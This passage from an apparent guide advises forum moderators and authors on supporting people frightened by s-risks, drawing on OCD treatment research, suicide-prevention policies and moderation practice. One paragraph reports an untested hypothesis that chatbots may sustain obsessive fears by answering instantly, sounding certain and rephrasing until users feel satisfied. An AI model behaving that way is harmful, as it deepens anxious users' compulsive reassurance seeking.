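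The standard treatment for obsessive–compulsive disorder is exposure and response prevention. As Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) describe it in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, patients work with a therapist to face whatever triggers the fear, without asking for reassurance, checking or doing anything else that would bring quick relief. They stay with the discomfort long enough to notice that the catastrophe they predicted hasn't happened and that they can bear not being sure. Somebody who fears contamination may learn within days that nobody fell ill. Evidence like that isn't available to somebody who fears the far future, so their treatment would probably have to rely mostly on learning to tolerate uncertainty.

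No trial has tested this treatment on fear of s-risks, but related treatments work well for similar fears. *Illness Anxiety Disorder*, a review of research on health anxiety, reports a pooled effect of 0.81 standard deviations for cognitive behavioural therapy, which also aims to reduce reassurance seeking. The average patient who had the therapy did better than about 79 per cent of people in the comparison groups. The interval around the pooled effect runs from 0.37 to 1.26, so the true benefit could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

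A moderator can't copy this treatment by refusing to answer, because patients agree to it and have a therapist beside them. In the interviews, everyone became more fearful when they couldn't get reassurance, and most kept asking or found someone else to ask. Halldorsson and Salkovskis therefore recommend replacing reassurance with support, which means helping the person cope with the distress instead of giving them more evidence about the danger. The case report *Co-occurring autism spectrum disorder (Level One) and obsessive-compulsive disorder* contrasts "It's going to be ok", which invites the patient to think of reasons why it won't be, with "You're doing great working through this", which makes no claim about the future.

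The evidence for this approach is promising but thin. In *Treatment of Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and excessive reassurance seeking* (2017), the same two researchers describe an older adult who had had severe OCD for seven decades. They measured the patient's reassurance seeking daily for almost a year while therapy encouraged the patient to seek support instead. By the end, the patient's OCD had fallen to the non-clinical range, and the improvement lasted. However, the study covers only one patient, who had skilled therapists.

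For authors and moderators, a reasonable proposal is to answer a frightened question properly once, with the odds, the uncertainty and the main reasons for doubt. Most people who ask are not obsessive and deserve a straight answer, and the emails to RationalWiki about the basilisk stopped after its editors published an explanation. If the same fear comes back in a new form, the reply can change:

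> I don't have a better answer than the one I gave on Tuesday, and I suspect another answer wouldn't help for long. It sounds like a rough evening. What has got you through evenings like this before? If this keeps taking over your days, a therapist who treats OCD or anxiety will recognize this pattern, whatever the fear is about.

People can also ask a chatbot the same question as often as they like. Zaboski and colleagues hypothesize that chatbots could keep obsessive fears going because they answer at once, sound certain and will rephrase an answer until the person is satisfied. Nobody has tested this, but it is a good reason not to send a frightened reader to a chatbot for another opinion on the odds.

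### Choices for moderators

Moderators can prepare before anyone is in crisis. Thorn and colleagues recommend pinning crisis lines where members can easily see them and publishing rules that explain what moderators will do if someone seems to be at risk. The notice also needs to say when no moderator is on duty. On a forum that discusses s-risks among other things, the notice belongs on a general help page, because pinning it above every s-risk thread would suggest that reading the thread is dangerous.

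Someone has to keep the notice up to date. LessWrong Wiki's *Suicide, Self-Harm, or Violent Content on LessWrong*, a policy page from about 2013, sensibly tells users to take every mention of suicide seriously and refer the person to professionals. But it still lists an outdated number for Samaritans, which could delay help for someone in a crisis.

When a distressed person posts in the middle of a debate, moderators can move the philosophical replies to a new thread and leave only supportive ones under the original post. Longer conversations about someone's safety belong in private messages, but one short public reply shows other members that somebody is dealing with it. HealthUnlocked's *Moderating High-Risk Content*, advice for the moderators of a network of health forums, suggests making such a post visible only to members and adding a warning to its title. Limiting its visibility is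 more useful, since warnings seldom stop people from looking.

Filters might help readers who feel overwhelmed but aren't in crisis. Users in an Effective Altruism Forum thread discussed tagging pessimistic posts about AI so that people could hide them. One objected that filtering out only bad news would distort readers' picture of the subject. That worry is fair for researchers, but a frightened person loses very little by hiding the topic for a month.

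Repeated posts from a distressed person need a gentler limit than spam. HealthUnlocked considers a site-wide ban for members who keep posting in crisis after moderators have repeatedly told them where to get help. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance also allows suspension, but warns that it can take away a valuable source of support, and asks moderators to explain the decision and review it regularly. S-risk forums could limit repeated questions without shutting the person out by giving them a single thread, closing duplicates with a link to it, and agreeing on a time when a moderator will check in.

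Moderators should quickly remove posts that describe a suicide method, contain a goodbye note or encourage suicide. The forum rules in the National Autistic Society's *Discussions about suicide and self-harm* also exclude posts that present suicide as a positive or inevitable solution. On an s-risk forum, that rule would cover even abstract arguments that death is a sensible response to the danger. The person who wrote the argument may also be asking for help, as the LessWrong reader was. A moderator can edit out the argument and leave the request for help, or remove the whole post and write to its author immediately.

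The National Suicide Prevention Alliance advises moderators to say why they removed a post, tell the author where to find help, and invite them to post again in safer words. HealthUnlocked tells moderators to take a screenshot before deleting a post, and to consider leaving a short explanation if many people had replied. Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk included few of these steps. The rule against promoting suicide also leaves people free to discuss s-risks and explain why a frightening argument is wrong. Members need a way to object when they think a moderator has gone too far, and the EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* gives an address for complaints about removals.

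A video maker or podcaster without moderators can report a distressed commenter through the platform's own tools. According to 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media*, Reddit responds to a report by offering the person a trained counsellor, and X sends them the 988 number. Tumblr no longer responds directly to such reports. If someone is in immediate danger, reporting takes too long, so the first call is to emergency services.

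### Limits, and care for the people who help

An untrained volunteer can ask whether somebody is safe, pass on a crisis line number and be kind. The 988 Lifeline discourages community managers from acting as mental health professionals, and the National Suicide Prevention Alliance reserves one-to-one therapeutic support for people with professional training. A single kind reply that includes a crisis line is an appropriate response, and volunteers may end a conversation after giving all the help they can. On some sites they can also share the decision with others. Stack Overflow's *Self-harm and suicide*, for example, asks users to flag worrying posts, which moderators pass to paid staff.

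Followers of well-known authors and speakers may feel that they know them and expect a personal answer. Thorn and colleagues advise people with large audiences to say publicly that they are not mental health professionals, and to explain who reads their messages and whether to expect a reply. An automatic email reply can give this information and include a crisis line.

Helping can also be hard on the helper. A moderator who calls the police will usually never learn what happened to the person, and the police may not be able to do anything if they have very little information. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance recommends sharing difficult decisions, talking to somebody after a shift, and not logging on outside working hours or from a personal device. It also suggests replying under a pseudonym or in the organisation's name, so that the work feels less personal.

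Moderators of an s-risk forum may be frightened of the same futures as the person they are helping. The National Suicide Prevention Alliance advises anyone who would feel unsafe replying to put their own well-being first and ask someone else to take over. A forum therefore needs at least two people who can answer. A sole moderator can arrange in advance for a friend or a moderator from another forum to step in.
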